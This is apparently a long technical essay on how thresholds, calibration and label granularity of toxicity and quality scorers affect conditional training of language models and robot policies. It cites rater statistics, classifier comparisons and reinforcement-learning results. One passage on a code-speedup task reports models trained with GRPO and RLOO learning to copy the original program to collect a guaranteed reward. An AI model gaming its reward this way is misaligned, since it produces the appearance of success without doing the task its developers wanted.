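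About two-thirds of the comments have only four raters, so chance decides many of the labels. A comment is labelled toxic if at least half of its raters call it toxic, so a two–two tie counts as toxic. If 40% of all readers would find a comment toxic, a panel of four has a 52% chance of labelling it toxic, and two separate panels would disagree about half the time. With ten raters, the chance of a toxic label would be 37%. With four raters, a comment is more likely than not to be labelled toxic once about 39% of readers would find it toxic, although the nominal threshold is 50%.

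A developer who trains a scorer on these yes-or-no labels and then thresholds its scores binarizes the data twice. The first time, a comment that 40% of its raters called toxic gets the same label, 0, as a comment that none of them did. A scorer can recover some of the difference by averaging over many similar comments, but it would learn more from the fraction of raters who called each comment toxic.

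It isn't clear whether Detoxify learned from the fractional or the binary labels. Jigsaw used the binary labels as the target in its 2019 competition, and Unitary used the competition's data to train the Detoxify model that Korbak and colleagues used in their experiments. Unitary describes the labels as combined ratings from up to ten people but doesn't say which version it used for training.

The meaning of Korbak and colleagues' threshold of 0.00056 depends heavily on what the score measures. If it is the fraction of readers who would object, then about one reader in 1,800 would object to text at the threshold. If it is the probability that at least two of four raters would object, then about one reader in 100 would. Both figures are right only if the scores are accurate that far down the scale.

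### Sentences and documents

A document containing one insult can pass a filter on its average score only if the threshold is lenient, like the 0.5 in the earlier example of one insult among 19 harmless sentences. At Korbak and colleagues' filtering threshold of 0.00078, if every other sentence scored 0.0005, a single "stupid essay" at 0.997 would remove any document shorter than about 3,500 sentences, the length of a short novel. The average depends on how toxic the worst sentences are, how many there are and how long the document is, so a developer can't tell from the threshold alone what it will remove.

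Another rule is to delete any document that contains a flagged sentence. This catches isolated insults but also deletes harmless documents. If the scorer wrongly flags 5% of harmless sentences and its errors are independent, a harmless 20-sentence document has a 64% chance of being deleted. Requiring three flagged sentences lowers that chance to about 8%, but then a document with one or two real insults can pass.

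Sentence-level control tokens avoid this choice. A false positive puts the bad token on one sentence and doesn't change the labels on the other 19, which may help explain why Korbak and colleagues got better results with sentence labels than with document labels. Sentence labels also suit Detoxify, which was trained mostly on short comments.

The disadvantage of sentence labels is that they ignore context. Suppose a news report quotes a racist remark and then condemns it. The quotation gets the bad token and the condemnation gets the good one. The model sees a civil response to abuse, which is useful, but it also learns that good text doesn't quote abuse. A document label could treat the whole passage as acceptable. A developer could instead show the scorer the preceding sentence, but context doesn't reliably correct a biased scorer. Haiku's labels make toxicity appear to rise as a conversation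 gets deeper, but human labels show no such rise. When *"You" Is Not Toxic* also gave Haiku the comment being answered, the false rise grew larger.

### What to do with the middle band

A developer can apply two thresholds to one scorer and treat the text between them separately. In the invented corpus, the strict cut can define the good label and the lenient cut the bad one:

| Group | Sentences | Toxic sentences | Toxic share |
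|---|---|---|---|
| Good: passes both cuts | 6,862 | 2 | 0.03% |
| Middle: fails only the strict cut | 2,468 | 18 | 0.7% |
| Bad: fails both cuts | 670 | 180 | 27% |

The good token is now as clean as it was under the strict threshold, and the bad token is as informative as it was under the lenient one, but a quarter of the data has neither label.

Leaving borderline text unlabelled, as the NVIDIA team did, lets the model learn from it without associating it with either token. But if only borderline text is unlabelled, the model's behaviour without a token will resemble that text, so some clear cases should be left unlabelled too. The NVIDIA team did not compare its arrangement with a single threshold.

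Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for text whose safety depends on context or on a company's policy, and it applied this label to the sentence about the wart. If a model were trained with a matching control token, a developer could decide afterwards whether a medical assistant should produce such text. But the token would cover dialect, swearing and surgery together, so using it to get one could also produce the others.

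Dropping the middle is simple but wasteful, because here it would remove 2,450 benign sentences to get rid of 18 toxic ones. Many of those benign sentences would come from the kinds of writing that scorers already handle badly. Dropping the middle also doesn't remove systematic bias. Before training their detoxification methods, Xu and colleagues dropped every comment that between 10% and 50% of raters had called toxic, and the methods still did disproportionate damage to African-American English. They did not run a version with those comments left in, so dropping them may have helped somewhat.

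A better judge might be more useful for checking the 670 flagged sentences than for settling the middle cases. Even if a perfect judge sorted all 2,468 middle sentences, the bad set would still be only 29% toxic, because the 490 benign sentences that failed both cuts would remain in it. Having the same judge check the flagged sentences instead would take about a quarter of the work and make the bad label entirely accurate. The flagged sentences include "Stupid essay", which scores 99.70%, too high to appear in any middle band.

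In a corpus the size of Korbak and colleagues', the flagged group would still contain about 11 million sentences. Only another model could judge that many, and it would make its own errors, as Haiku does with "you", but people can check a sample. *"You" Is Not Toxic* used a model's scores to choose which comments human raters should label, then used those labels to correct the model's overall statistics. A thousand human labels were enough to rule out the false rise in toxicity that Haiku had produced. A developer could use a similar sample to check whether a scorer wrongly flags one dialect or group more than another. Human labels will not settle every case. The two students in Stranisci and colleagues' study agreed on 85% of the sentences. Where people disagree about a text, a soft label that records how many of them objected is more accurate than either token.

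## Calibration of the scorer and the meaning of a threshold

A scorer can rank texts correctly and still give them the wrong scores. Suppose one scorer gives a recipe, a sneer and a death threat scores of 0.01, 0.3 and 0.9, while another gives them 0.2, 0.6 and 0.99. A percentile threshold that labels the worst third of the texts bad selects only the threat with either scorer. A fixed threshold of 0.5 selects only the threat with the first scorer, but selects both the sneer and the threat with the second.

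Applying a strictly increasing transformation to the scores, such as squaring them or taking their logarithms, leaves every text's label unchanged under a percentile threshold but can change labels under a fixed one. A developer who uses a percentile therefore relies only on how the scorer ranks texts, while one who copies a threshold of 0.5 from a paper also relies on the scores' exact values.

### Checking and correcting the numbers

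A scorer is *calibrated* if each score equals the share of texts with that score that are toxic, so that 30% of the texts that score 0.3 are toxic. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) writes this as E[Y | S = s] = s, where S is the score and Y is 1 for a toxic text and 0 otherwise. To check calibration, a developer asks people to label a sample of texts, groups the texts by score, and compares each group's average score with its share of toxic texts. The following *reliability table* shows this comparison for 10,000 sentences, using invented data.

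| Score | Average score | Sentences | Toxic sentences | Observed toxic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | 0.01 | 9,000 | 18 | 0.2% |
| 0.1–0.3 | 0.20 | 400 | 12 | 3% |
| 0.3–0.5 | 0.40 | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| 0.5–0.7 | 0.60 | 150 | 45 | 30% |
| 0.7–0.9 | 0.80 | 125 | 35 | 28% |
| 0.9–1 | 0.95 | 125 | 100 | 80% |

This scorer overstates toxicity throughout. A threshold of 0.5 flags 400 sentences, of which only 180 (45%) are toxic. Calibration is usually summarized by the *expected calibration error*, which averages the gap between the score and the observed share of toxic sentences over all the sentences. Here it is only 0.033, because nine-tenths of the sentences are in the lowest-scoring group, where the gap is tiny. Among sentences that score between 0.7 and 0.9, the gap is 0.52. For a developer who plans to cut at 0.5, the rows around 0.5 are more useful than the average.

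*Recalibration* fits a correction to the labelled sample and applies it to every score. *Platt scaling* converts a score s to log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), multiplies by a, adds b, and converts back to a score. Logistic regression on the human labels finds a and b. In the example they are about 1 and −1.75, which turns 0.6 into 0.21, 0.8 into 0.41 and 0.95 into 0.77. A cut at 0.5 on the corrected scores is the same as a cut at 0.85 on the original ones.

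*Temperature scaling*, the method that Plaud and colleagues study, uses only the multiplier a. It makes scores more or less extreme but leaves 0.5 unchanged. It therefore can't change any label when the threshold is 0.5, the most popular fixed choice, however much it improves calibration elsewhere.

*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of toxicity. It fits the non-decreasing step function that best matches the labels, merging neighbouring groups when the higher-scoring one has a smaller observed share of toxic sentences. In the table, the groups at 0.5–0.7 and 0.7–0.9 merge, and all 275 sentences get a corrected score of 0.29. The method can fit any rising curve, but it needs more labels than Platt scaling and it creates ties. A percentile threshold that falls among the 275 tied sentences can't divide them without another rule, such as ranking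 them by their original scores.

A scorer can be perfectly calibrated without being useful. Plaud and colleagues point out that this is true of a scorer that gives every text the corpus's overall toxicity rate, since it can't distinguish toxic texts from the rest. Recalibration also can't fix a poor ranking. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test of Perspective on congressional tweets that human coders had marked for political incivility. Even at the best possible threshold, Perspective's F1 score was only 0.33. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flags that are right with the share of uncivil tweets found.

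### What a cut at 0.00056 separates

Korbak and colleagues set their toxicity threshold at 0.00056, but hardly anyone would call a sentence toxic for scoring that. The score is also very hard to check as a probability. If it were accurate, a developer would have to collect labels for about 18,000 sentences scoring near the threshold to expect ten toxic ones, and the raters' mistakes could easily outnumber those ten.

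The cut is better read as a rank, "the lowest-scoring 5%", but the ranking is least trustworthy among very low scores. The standard training penalty for a harmless text with score s is −ln(1 − s), which is almost equal to s when s is small. Lowering a harmless comment's score from 0.6 to 0.5 reduces the penalty by 0.22 nats, but lowering it from 0.00056 to 0.0005 reduces it by only 0.00006. Training therefore does almost nothing to make the classifier order harmless texts by how harmless they are. Their order probably depends on whatever else moves the score slightly, such as topic, length, formality or the presence of a personal pronoun.

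Results from a related scorer suggest how much ordinary text lies in this range. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) used Detoxify's original model to score 2,000 continuations by a small Qwen model. (Korbak and colleagues used a later Detoxify model, whose lowest scores may differ.) The average score was 0.0027, and the highest-scoring tenth averaged 0.0206, so the other nine-tenths averaged about 0.0007. This is close to the threshold, even though the prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, which includes many toxic openings.

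Small differences in score can also separate large shares of a corpus. Korbak and colleagues' thresholds for sentences and documents differ by about 0.0002, yet one kept 5% of the data and the other 25%. The comparison is rough because the units differ. A developer who reused the 0.00056 threshold with another version of Detoxify, or on another corpus, could label a very different share of the data good. Stating the percentile along with the score would avoid this problem.

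### Crowding at the top of the scale

Detoxify's scores bunch together at the high end too. Zhou gives three continuations by Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model. A character's talk of a live-streamed murder scores 0.9956, a football fan's profane complaint about a losing season scores 0.9951, and an account of passengers shouting abuse at a driver scores 0.9978. A threshold could be set between these scores, but it wouldn't separate violence from swearing, since the report of other people's abuse scores highest.

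Converting the scores to log-odds fixed the distortion that bunching had caused in Zhou's statistics on extreme scores. The three texts then score 5.4, 5.3 and 6.1, which are easier to tell apart. But log-odds rise with the original score, so the texts stay in the same order and thresholds can only divide them in the same ways as before. A developer who wants a separate label for threats needs a scorer that measures threats, rather than a finer cut on this one. Zhou chose the three texts as illustrations, so they don't show how often the order at the top is wrong. Errors in that order hardly matter for a single cut at 0.5, because all three texts fall on the bad side of it.

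### Seven classifiers at two thresholds

The clearest comparison of fixed and matched thresholds comes from *"You" Is Not Toxic*, published in October 2026. It applies seven classifiers to 1.25 million news comments, of which human raters found 7.6% toxic. Each classifier runs once at its usual threshold and once at a threshold that flags 7.6% of the comments. For each threshold, the table gives three figures. The first is the share of flagged comments that the raters also found toxic, calculated from the published error rates. The second is how many percentage points the toxic share rises when the number of comments under an article doubles. The third is how many times more likely a reply is to be toxic if the comment it answers is toxic.

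| Classifier | Flagged at usual threshold | Toxic share of flagged: usual, matched | Rise per doubling: usual, matched | Reply ratio: usual, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify (original) | 3.8% | 70%, 54% | 0.15, 0.32 | 3.44, 2.70 |
| Detoxify (unbiased) | 7.0% | 76%, 73% | 0.25, 0.29 | 2.76, 2.65 |
| IMSYPP | 37.3% | 18%, 45% | 1.58, 0.34 | 1.72, 2.47 |
| s-nlp RoBERTa | 8.3% | 70%, 73% | 0.33, 0.31 | 2.67, 2.76 |
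| martin-ha DistilBERT | 5.2% | 73%, 62% | 0.25, 0.36 | 3.33, 2.85 |
| Dynabench hate | 6.6% | 18%, 18% | 0.16, 0.22 | 2.66, 2.58 |
| CardiffNLP offensive | 15.5% | 38%, 56% | 0.56, 0.30 | 2.30, 2.83 |
| Human raters | 7.6% | – | 0.32 | 2.39 |

At their usual thresholds, the classifiers' estimates of how fast toxicity rises with the size of a discussion differ by a factor of ten. At matched thresholds, the estimates range only from 0.22 to 0.36, and the human figure is 0.32. The reply ratios also become more similar, though they all stay above the human one. Avalle and colleagues had earlier used the original Detoxify and IMSYPP, a hate speech classifier, to check results obtained with Perspective. The two checks gave different results mainly because one flagged 4% of comments and the other 37%.

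Much of this effect comes from where the threshold is set rather than from classifier errors. When the researchers ranked comments by the share of human raters who called them toxic and flagged the top 22%, the rise per doubling was 0.93, compared with 0.32 when they used a different threshold on the same human votes.

Matching the flag rate doesn't correct the ranking, however. For reply threads, human labels show the toxic share rising by 0.15 points per doubling, while IMSYPP shows it rising by 0.35 at its usual threshold and falling by 0.20 at the matched one. Dynabench's hate speech classifier, which targets a narrower kind of text, comes fairly close to the human figures in the table, yet more than four-fifths of the comments it flags are not toxic by the raters' standard. Such errors can cancel out in a trend over a million comments, but not for a language model that trains on the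 individual labels.

A control token would mean something quite different at the two thresholds. With IMSYPP at its usual threshold, 18% of the comments after the bad token would be toxic, compared with 45% at the matched threshold. For the original Detoxify, the matched threshold makes the bad class less pure but finds 54% of the toxic comments instead of 35%. Three of the classifiers (Detoxify's unbiased model, s-nlp and martin-ha) were trained partly on labels from this collection of comments, so they would probably do less well on other data. A developer with a new web corpus would also have to estimate the human flag rate from a labelled sample.

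### Moving a scorer to new text

A scorer that is calibrated on one collection of text can lose its calibration on another with a different base rate of toxicity, even if toxic and harmless texts each look the same in both. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw, according to its technical documentation, normalized Perspective's scores on a set in which half of the texts were toxic. If the scores were perfectly calibrated on that set, the odds of toxicity at each score would have to be multiplied by 0.02/0.98 for a corpus where 2% of the text is toxic. A score of 0.8 would then mean an 80% chance of toxicity (odds of 4 to 1) on the balanced set but a 7.5% chance in the corpus, where a text would need a score of 0.98 to have an even chance of being toxic. Treating the score as the probability that a text is toxic also conflicts with Perspective's user documentation, where 0.8 means that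 eight in ten readers would object.

A shift in the base rate alone leaves the order of the texts unchanged, and Platt scaling can correct it by changing b. A new kind of text is harder to correct for, because the order may change too. The original Detoxify model was trained on comments from Wikipedia talk pages. *"You" Is Not Toxic* measures Detoxify's agreement with human raters by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It reports 0.91 on talk-page conversations labelled for personal attacks and 0.50 on news comments at the matched threshold. Some of the talk-page comments may have been in Detoxify's training data, which would inflate the first figure.

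Web pages and code differ even more from talk pages. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of its input, an undocumented limit, so a long web page's score reflects only its opening lines. In code, "kill the child process" is routine, but in the comments used to train a scorer, such words appear mostly in threats. A percentile threshold would still select the intended share of the code, but it might select the wrong lines. The only sure way to check calibration on a new kind of text is to make a reliability table from that text.

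### Scorers that change without notice

A company that hosts a scorer can retrain it, and the same threshold may then classify the same text differently. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) documented this for Perspective in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. They rescored the prompts of RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, more than two years after the original scoring. At the same threshold of 0.5, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although the paper's text gives 49%. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 moved the other way.

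Gehman and colleagues had drawn 25,000 full sentences for the dataset from each quarter of the score range, so a quarter of them originally scored 0.75 or more. After the rescoring, only 5% did, and a quarter scored 0.5 or more. To keep flagging the highest-scoring quarter, a developer would have had to lower the threshold from 0.75 to 0.5. A percentile threshold would have made that adjustment automatically, but it would not have selected exactly the same sentences, because retraining also changes how the scorer ranks sentences.

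The change also affected comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark, had scored the outputs of 37 language models at different times over about six months. Rescoring all the saved outputs together changed the measured share of toxic text for 13 models and the ranks of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd with the same outputs. Jigsaw ran an announcement group but said it could not announce every update. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed set of texts and rescoring it whenever a new model joins a benchmark. The same precaution would work for a training corpus that takes months to score.

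As of early December 2026, Perspective is still running but will shut down at the end of the month. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access and larger quotas after February, and it offers no help with moving to another service. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. A developer could run a replacement scorer on the same texts and find the threshold that flags the same share of them as Perspective did at 0.5. The new threshold would be as strict as the old one, but it could flag different texts.

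Replacements can drift as well, though downloadable ones stay fixed. OpenAI's moderation service offers a model name ending in "latest", and the model behind that name may change. Labels can also change when the same request is repeated. *"You" Is Not Toxic* labelled 60,668 comments twice with Claude Haiku 5.5 at identical settings, and 2.4% of the labels changed.

Some hosted language models return only a yes or no and hide the underlying score. Plaud and colleagues show that a developer can still measure calibration if the service lets users raise or lower the chance of a particular answer. Each adjustment changes the score at which the answer flips, so the developer can choose a threshold and find out with one query whether a labelled text scores above or below it. This method needs more labelled texts than one that uses visible scores. By the paper's bounds, ten times as many labelled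 texts reduce the squared error of the estimate about 2.5-fold, compared with 4.6-fold when the scores are visible.

### One cut for groups with different calibration

A scorer can be calibrated over a whole corpus but badly calibrated within each part of it, if it overstates toxicity in one part and understates it in another. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that Perspective scored at 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Other researchers found that Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. No single correction to the scores can fix this, because it would change the Hindi insult's score and the score of every English text rated 0.10 by the same amount. Each language needs its own correction or threshold.

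Groups can also differ in ways that few people would think to check. At the matched threshold, the original Detoxify flags 2.6% of harmless news comments that don't contain the word "you" and 8.4% of those that use it four or more times. That difference is much smaller than Claude Haiku's but larger than an individual human rater's.

Perfect calibration within every group doesn't make error rates equal across groups. Suppose a scorer gives every sentence either 0.1 or 0.6 and is calibrated in two groups of 1,000 sentences each. In group A, 100 sentences score 0.6, and in group B, 300 do. A threshold of 0.5 wrongly flags 40 of the 850 harmless sentences in group A (4.7%) and 120 of the 750 in group B (16%). Separate thresholds could bring the two rates closer, but the labels would then mean different things in the two groups, so the developer has to decide whether similar error rates or consistent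 labels matter more.

### What reaches the conditioned model

If the scores are wrong but in the right order, a percentile threshold produces the same labels as correct scores would, so the error has no effect on the model. With a fixed threshold, the same error changes the good share, α. If someone had trained on the RealToxicityPrompts prompts with a threshold of 0.5, Perspective's retraining would have raised α from 0.78 to 0.88. The good token's ideal divergence from the original data would have fallen from 0.25 to 0.13 nats, with no change to the text or the published threshold.

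Errors that differ between groups do more harm, because they change which texts follow the good token. Xu and colleagues' work on dialect is relevant, but no study described so far, including theirs, varied only the scorer's calibration. A direct test would be to train one model on raw scores and another on recalibrated scores, using the same text and the same fixed threshold. A third model, trained on raw scores with the percentile set to label the same share of text good as for the second model, would show whether recalibration changed anything besides α.

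Changes to the scorer can also make training seem to have improved a model. UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, had an average worst-case toxicity of 33.2% in its published results. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text a few months later, the figure was 23.6%. A developer who compared new scores for a conditioned model with published scores for an older model could mistake a drop of that size for the effect of the control tokens.

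## Two labels, several labels or the raw score

A percentile threshold relies on the classifier's ranking of the texts, but a single threshold discards most of that ranking. A developer who trusts the ranking can keep more of it by dividing the data into several groups or by giving the model the score itself.

Using more than two labels lets the developer choose the strictness after training, which two labels don't allow. For an ideal learner, though, the extra labels don't make better text available. Suppose each of the five bands of sentences in the earlier example had its own token. Asking for the cleanest band would produce exactly the text that a good token would produce with a cut after that band. If that text turned out to be too bland, the developer could pick at random among the tokens for the first three bands, in proportion to their sizes, and get the text that a cut after band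 3 would have given.

Finer labels also give the model more information about each sentence. In the same example, knowing a sentence's band can reduce the average loss by up to 1.16 nats, compared with 0.69 for a cut through the middle and 0.10 for a cut after band 4. Real models learn each label from a limited number of examples, some of them mislabelled, so only experiments can show whether the extra detail helps.

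### Training towards a single threshold

The clearest evidence that binarization can do harm comes from reinforcement learning. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, treat a reward between 0 and 1 as a family of yes-or-no events, one for each possible threshold τ. The *tail probability* p(τ) is the chance that an output's reward exceeds τ. It falls as τ rises, and the expected reward is the area under its curve:

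E[R] = ∫₀¹ p(τ) dτ

Suppose a model produces outputs with rewards of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 equally often. All of its outputs clear a threshold below 0.2, two-thirds clear one between 0.2 and 0.6, and one-third clear one between 0.6 and 0.9. The area under the curve of these fractions against the threshold is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 1/3 ≈ 0.57, which is the mean reward. A developer who binarizes at 0.5 keeps only the curve's height at that threshold, which is two-thirds. If the model improved every 0.6 output to 0.9, the mean would rise to 0.67, but the height at 0.5 would stay the same.

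Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the area under the curve, while the new method, TailRL, maximizes the area under its logarithm. This weights each threshold by 1/p(τ), so thresholds that the model rarely clears count most. TailRL draws a group of outputs and, at each threshold, divides one unit of credit equally among the outputs that exceed it. In a group with one output of each kind, the three get credits of 0.07, 0.27 and 0.57. The best output gets about twice the credit of the next best, although its reward is only 1.5 times as high.

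When the reward can only be 0 or 1, every threshold marks the same event, and TailRL becomes an earlier method, MaxRL, which maximizes the logarithm of the success rate. The team could therefore test binarization unusually cleanly, by using the same kind of objective on a continuous reward and on thresholded versions of it.

The test task was to draw a box around an object in a photograph. The reward was the overlap with the correct box, meaning the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The table gives the approximate proportion of new photographs on which each model's box exceeded each of three levels of overlap.

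| Reward used in training | Overlap above 0.5 | Overlap above 0.75 | Overlap above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, cut at 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Binary, cut at 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Continuous | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.39 |

Each binary model matched the continuous one up to its own threshold and did worse above it. Once a box passes 0.5, a reward with a cut at 0.5 does not increase if the model tightens the box further. Drawing more sample boxes per photograph during training did not close the gap, because each extra sample could still receive only one of the same two rewards.

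The stricter cut did no harm at the easier levels here, but it would if the model rarely reached the threshold. In the team's maze task, the weakest starting model found a shortest path in only 0.012% of attempts. With 16 attempts per maze, a label only for shortest paths would appear in about one maze in 500. A continuous reward that gives partial credit for ending closer to the goal can still rank the other attempts.

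The overlap reward was exact because the team computed it from the correct box, so an overlap of 0.9 is better than one of 0.8. Toxicity scores rank harmless sentences much less reliably, and a model trained on their full order could learn irrelevant differences. Reinforcement learning also pushes a model repeatedly towards higher reward, whereas conditional training teaches it to reproduce the mix of text above the threshold. A conditioned model would likewise not learn to favour better text above the threshold, but the size of the resulting loss could be quite different.

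Keeping the full score doesn't guarantee that training uses it well. GRPO and RLOO, two common methods that maximize average reward, used the same continuous overlap score as TailRL and did worse, even with 64 times as many samples per photograph. The binary models matched TailRL on the easiest test, so GRPO and RLOO must have trailed them there too.

In another of the team's tasks, the model rewrote programs to run faster. The reward was the speedup, or zero if the new program gave wrong answers. With GRPO and RLOO, the model learned to copy the original program, which reliably earns a reward of 1, while TailRL reached an average of 2.92. At the start, only 2.1% of rewrites were both correct and faster. A label for "correct and faster than the original" would have rewarded only those rewrites and not copies. The team did not try this, but a well-placed threshold might work better than the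 raw score when a safe shortcut earns a higher average score than attempting the task.

A method that uses raw scores also depends on the scorer's scale. Ramasubramanian and colleagues prove that giving some thresholds more weight than others is equivalent to stretching or compressing the reward. Detoxify gives most ordinary sentences scores very close to zero, so a method that weights all thresholds equally would give almost no weight to the differences among them.

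### Two labels on robots

Robotics experiments have favoured two labels. In *STEAM*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer to estimate from two camera frames, 1.6 seconds apart, how much progress the robot made compared with an expert. They use the lowest score from three copies of the scorer, which guards against overconfidence in unfamiliar situations. The team labels the top 80% of frames from expert demonstrations as good, along with the top 30% from the robot's own attempts and human corrections. If all recordings are equally long, about 61% of the towel-folding frames are labelled good.

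The team compared these labels with advantage-weighted regression, using weights of exp(A/β) for a continuous score A. The scorer, data and starting model were the same. The robot folded the towel successfully in 92.3% of trials with labels, 73.3% with weights and 33.3% with plain imitation. Amin and colleagues had also found that conditioning worked better than weighting for π*0.6.

Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to the limited range of their scores, from −1 to 1. With β = 1, the best frame would have only 7.4 times the weight of the worst, so a large number of frames of a stalled robot could together still strongly influence the policy. The threshold keeps most of those frames out of the good class. But this explanation depends on β, because at β = 0.25 the ratio would be about 3,000.

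The two policies also differed in more than the number of levels. The labelled policy used guidance at generation, with a strength of 2.5, to strengthen the effect of its label, but the weighted policy had no label to guide it. The percentages correspond to 12 successes in 13 trials and 11 in 15, or multiples of these. If there were only 13 and 15 trials, the gap could easily be due to chance. The experiment supports labels over a mild form of weighting, but it does not show whether conditioning on the continuous score would have worked as well.

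Another experiment by the team suggests that detail matters more in the scorer than in the label. The scorer learns by sorting the time between two frames into bins, and the team varied the number of bins while always giving the policy two labels. Success was 92.3% with 32 bins, 54.6% with eight and 27.3% with two, which is worse than plain imitation. With two bins, the scorer learns only which of the two frames comes first. Almost every stretch of forward movement then gets about the same score, so the scores are a poor basis for ranking the stretches and applying a percentile threshold. A developer who wants two labels should therefore train the scorer on fine distinctions and then apply the threshold to its scores.

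Even with a fine-grained scorer, a threshold can have little to separate if the data is uniformly good. In a simple pick-and-place task, the scores of 50 expert demonstrations bunched near the maximum, so a cut at the top 80% divided frames of almost equal quality. A policy trained on those labels did slightly worse than plain imitation, which succeeded 63.8% of the time. Adding the robot's own attempts, which varied much more in quality, raised success to 80%.

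In *ALIGN*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) directly varied the number of labels. One robot stacked bowls and another hung a key on a hook, and half of their training demonstrations included deliberate mistakes and retries. The team gave the policy its label as words in the prompt or through a direct connection to the part of the model that produces movements. At test time, they always gave it the best label. The table shows the number of successes in 30 trials.

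| How the policy gets the label | Number of labels | Bowl stacking | Key hanging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 2 | 21 | 12 |
| Prompt | 3 | 20 | 6 |
| Prompt | 4 | 20 | 5 |
| Direct connection | 2 | 27 | 17 |
| Direct connection | 3 | 26 | 10 |

More labels never helped. For bowl stacking, the difference between two and three labels was a single trial. The gap was larger for key hanging, but very uncertain with 30 trials. With the direct connection, the 95% intervals for the success rate were 39% to 73% for two labels and 19% to 51% for three.

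The three-label version provides little evidence about whether to rank good data more finely, because the third label only splits the remaining data into "mid" and "bad". A classifier trained to judge time gaps labels a moment good if the robot seems to have moved forward by more than 30 frames' worth of normal progress. With two labels, only about 4% to 6% of the frames fell outside the good label. That label means the same thing in both versions, so an ideal learner would behave identically when asked for it. Any real drop in performance must come from classifier errors or the difficulty of learning rare labels. In the direct version, the team also coded good, mid and bad as 1, 0.8 and 0, which may have made good and mid hard to tell apart. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test conditioning on a calibrated continuous score.

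Wang and colleagues are mainly concerned with errors near the threshold. The π*0.6 method subtracts one value estimate from another and then applies a cut, so a small error in either estimate can flip a label. They trained their classifier to predict the label directly. With labels in the prompt, it led to 21 successes on bowls and 12 on keys, compared with 15 and 8 for their version of the π*0.6 scorer. Part of this difference may come from where the cut was placed. On bowls, about 98% of the frames that each method labelled good were truly good, but the π*0.6 version found only 71% of the good frames, while the classifier found 79%. A more lenient percentile might have recovered some of the frames it missed.

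### Levels that a scorer cannot tell apart

Several labels are useful only if the scorer can assign them reliably. In *Raising Bars, Not Parameters*, Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) built classifiers for the educational value and toxicity of Hindi web text. A large language model rated 320,000 documents from 1 to 5 on each scale, and the team trained small classifiers to reproduce the ratings. The table compares the classifiers' performance on all five levels with their performance when the levels are grouped into two, split between 2 and 3 for educational value and between 3 and 4 for toxicity. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

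| Classifier | Five levels: accuracy | Five levels: macro F1 | One cut: accuracy | One cut: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educational value | 72% | 0.49 | 91% | 0.81 |
| Toxicity | 70% | 0.47 | 90% | 0.74 |

Merging classes always makes a task easier, because confusing a 1 with a 2 no longer counts as a mistake, but the improvement still shows where the errors fall. The educational classifier gives 28% of documents the wrong level but puts only 9% on the wrong side of the cut. About two-thirds of its errors therefore don't affect a binary label, though all of them would affect a model with five control tokens. These figures measure agreement with another model's ratings, and agreement with human readers could be lower.

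Errors do the most damage at the top of the scale, where there is the least text. In the finished Hindi corpus, level 5 for educational value has 164 million tokens, compared with 14.3 billion at level 4. If the classifier wrongly promoted 1% of the level-4 text, that text would make up most of level 5. The model would then mostly learn to associate the level-5 label with level-4 text.

Fatimah and colleagues still used the finer levels to train one of their language models in three stages, moving towards higher-scoring text and repeating the level-5 documents five times in the last stage. That model also trained on English text, unlike the simpler Hindi-only model they compared it with, so the comparison can't show whether the finer levels helped.

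### Ranked groups

A compromise is to divide the data by score into several groups of equal size. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) does this to make the larger version of GPT-2 less toxic after pretraining. The model writes continuations of prompts, and Perspective scores them. The method sorts the continuations into five groups, puts a token before each continuation to mark its group, and trains the model on all five groups with a penalty for diverging from the original model. The model then writes new continuations after the token for the least toxic group, and the cycle repeats.

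Quark reduced the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts from 52% to 3.5%, with little loss of fluency. PPO reduced it to 4.4%. Perspective provided the scores for both training and evaluation, but human raters also found an improvement. They rated Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. They favored Quark and PPO equally often.

When Lu and colleagues raised the number of groups, toxicity fell further and language quality got slightly worse. These changes could come from the finer labels or from the best group getting smaller. The best token marks the top 20% of the text with five groups and the top 11% with nine. The best group's ideal divergence from the whole pool therefore rises from 1.6 to 2.2 nats, much as it would with two labels and a stricter cut. To separate the two effects, the team would have had to keep the top group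 at 20% and compare using one label for the rest with using four.

The lower groups were useful as training data. When Lu and colleagues trained only on the best group, the chance of toxic text fell from 3.5% to 1.4%, but the output became much less fluent and more repetitive, with the share of distinct two-word sequences dropping from 0.79 to 0.43. They suspect that the model overfitted to the small top group. Wang and colleagues also found that labelling worked better than deletion when a third robot learned to open a wardrobe door. The robot succeeded in 43 of 50 trials with labels and in 38 when they deleted the frames that the same classifier rejected. Neither result shows that the rejected data needs more than one label.

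### Scores as background information

A score can also help a model learn when nobody uses it to steer the output. The best evidence that fine scores help in this way is Fan and colleagues' pretraining experiment, where finer quality scores gave a small benefit and rounded ones gave none. All their documents had already passed the FineWeb-Edu cut, so the gain came from differences above the threshold. The robot experiments did not examine such differences.

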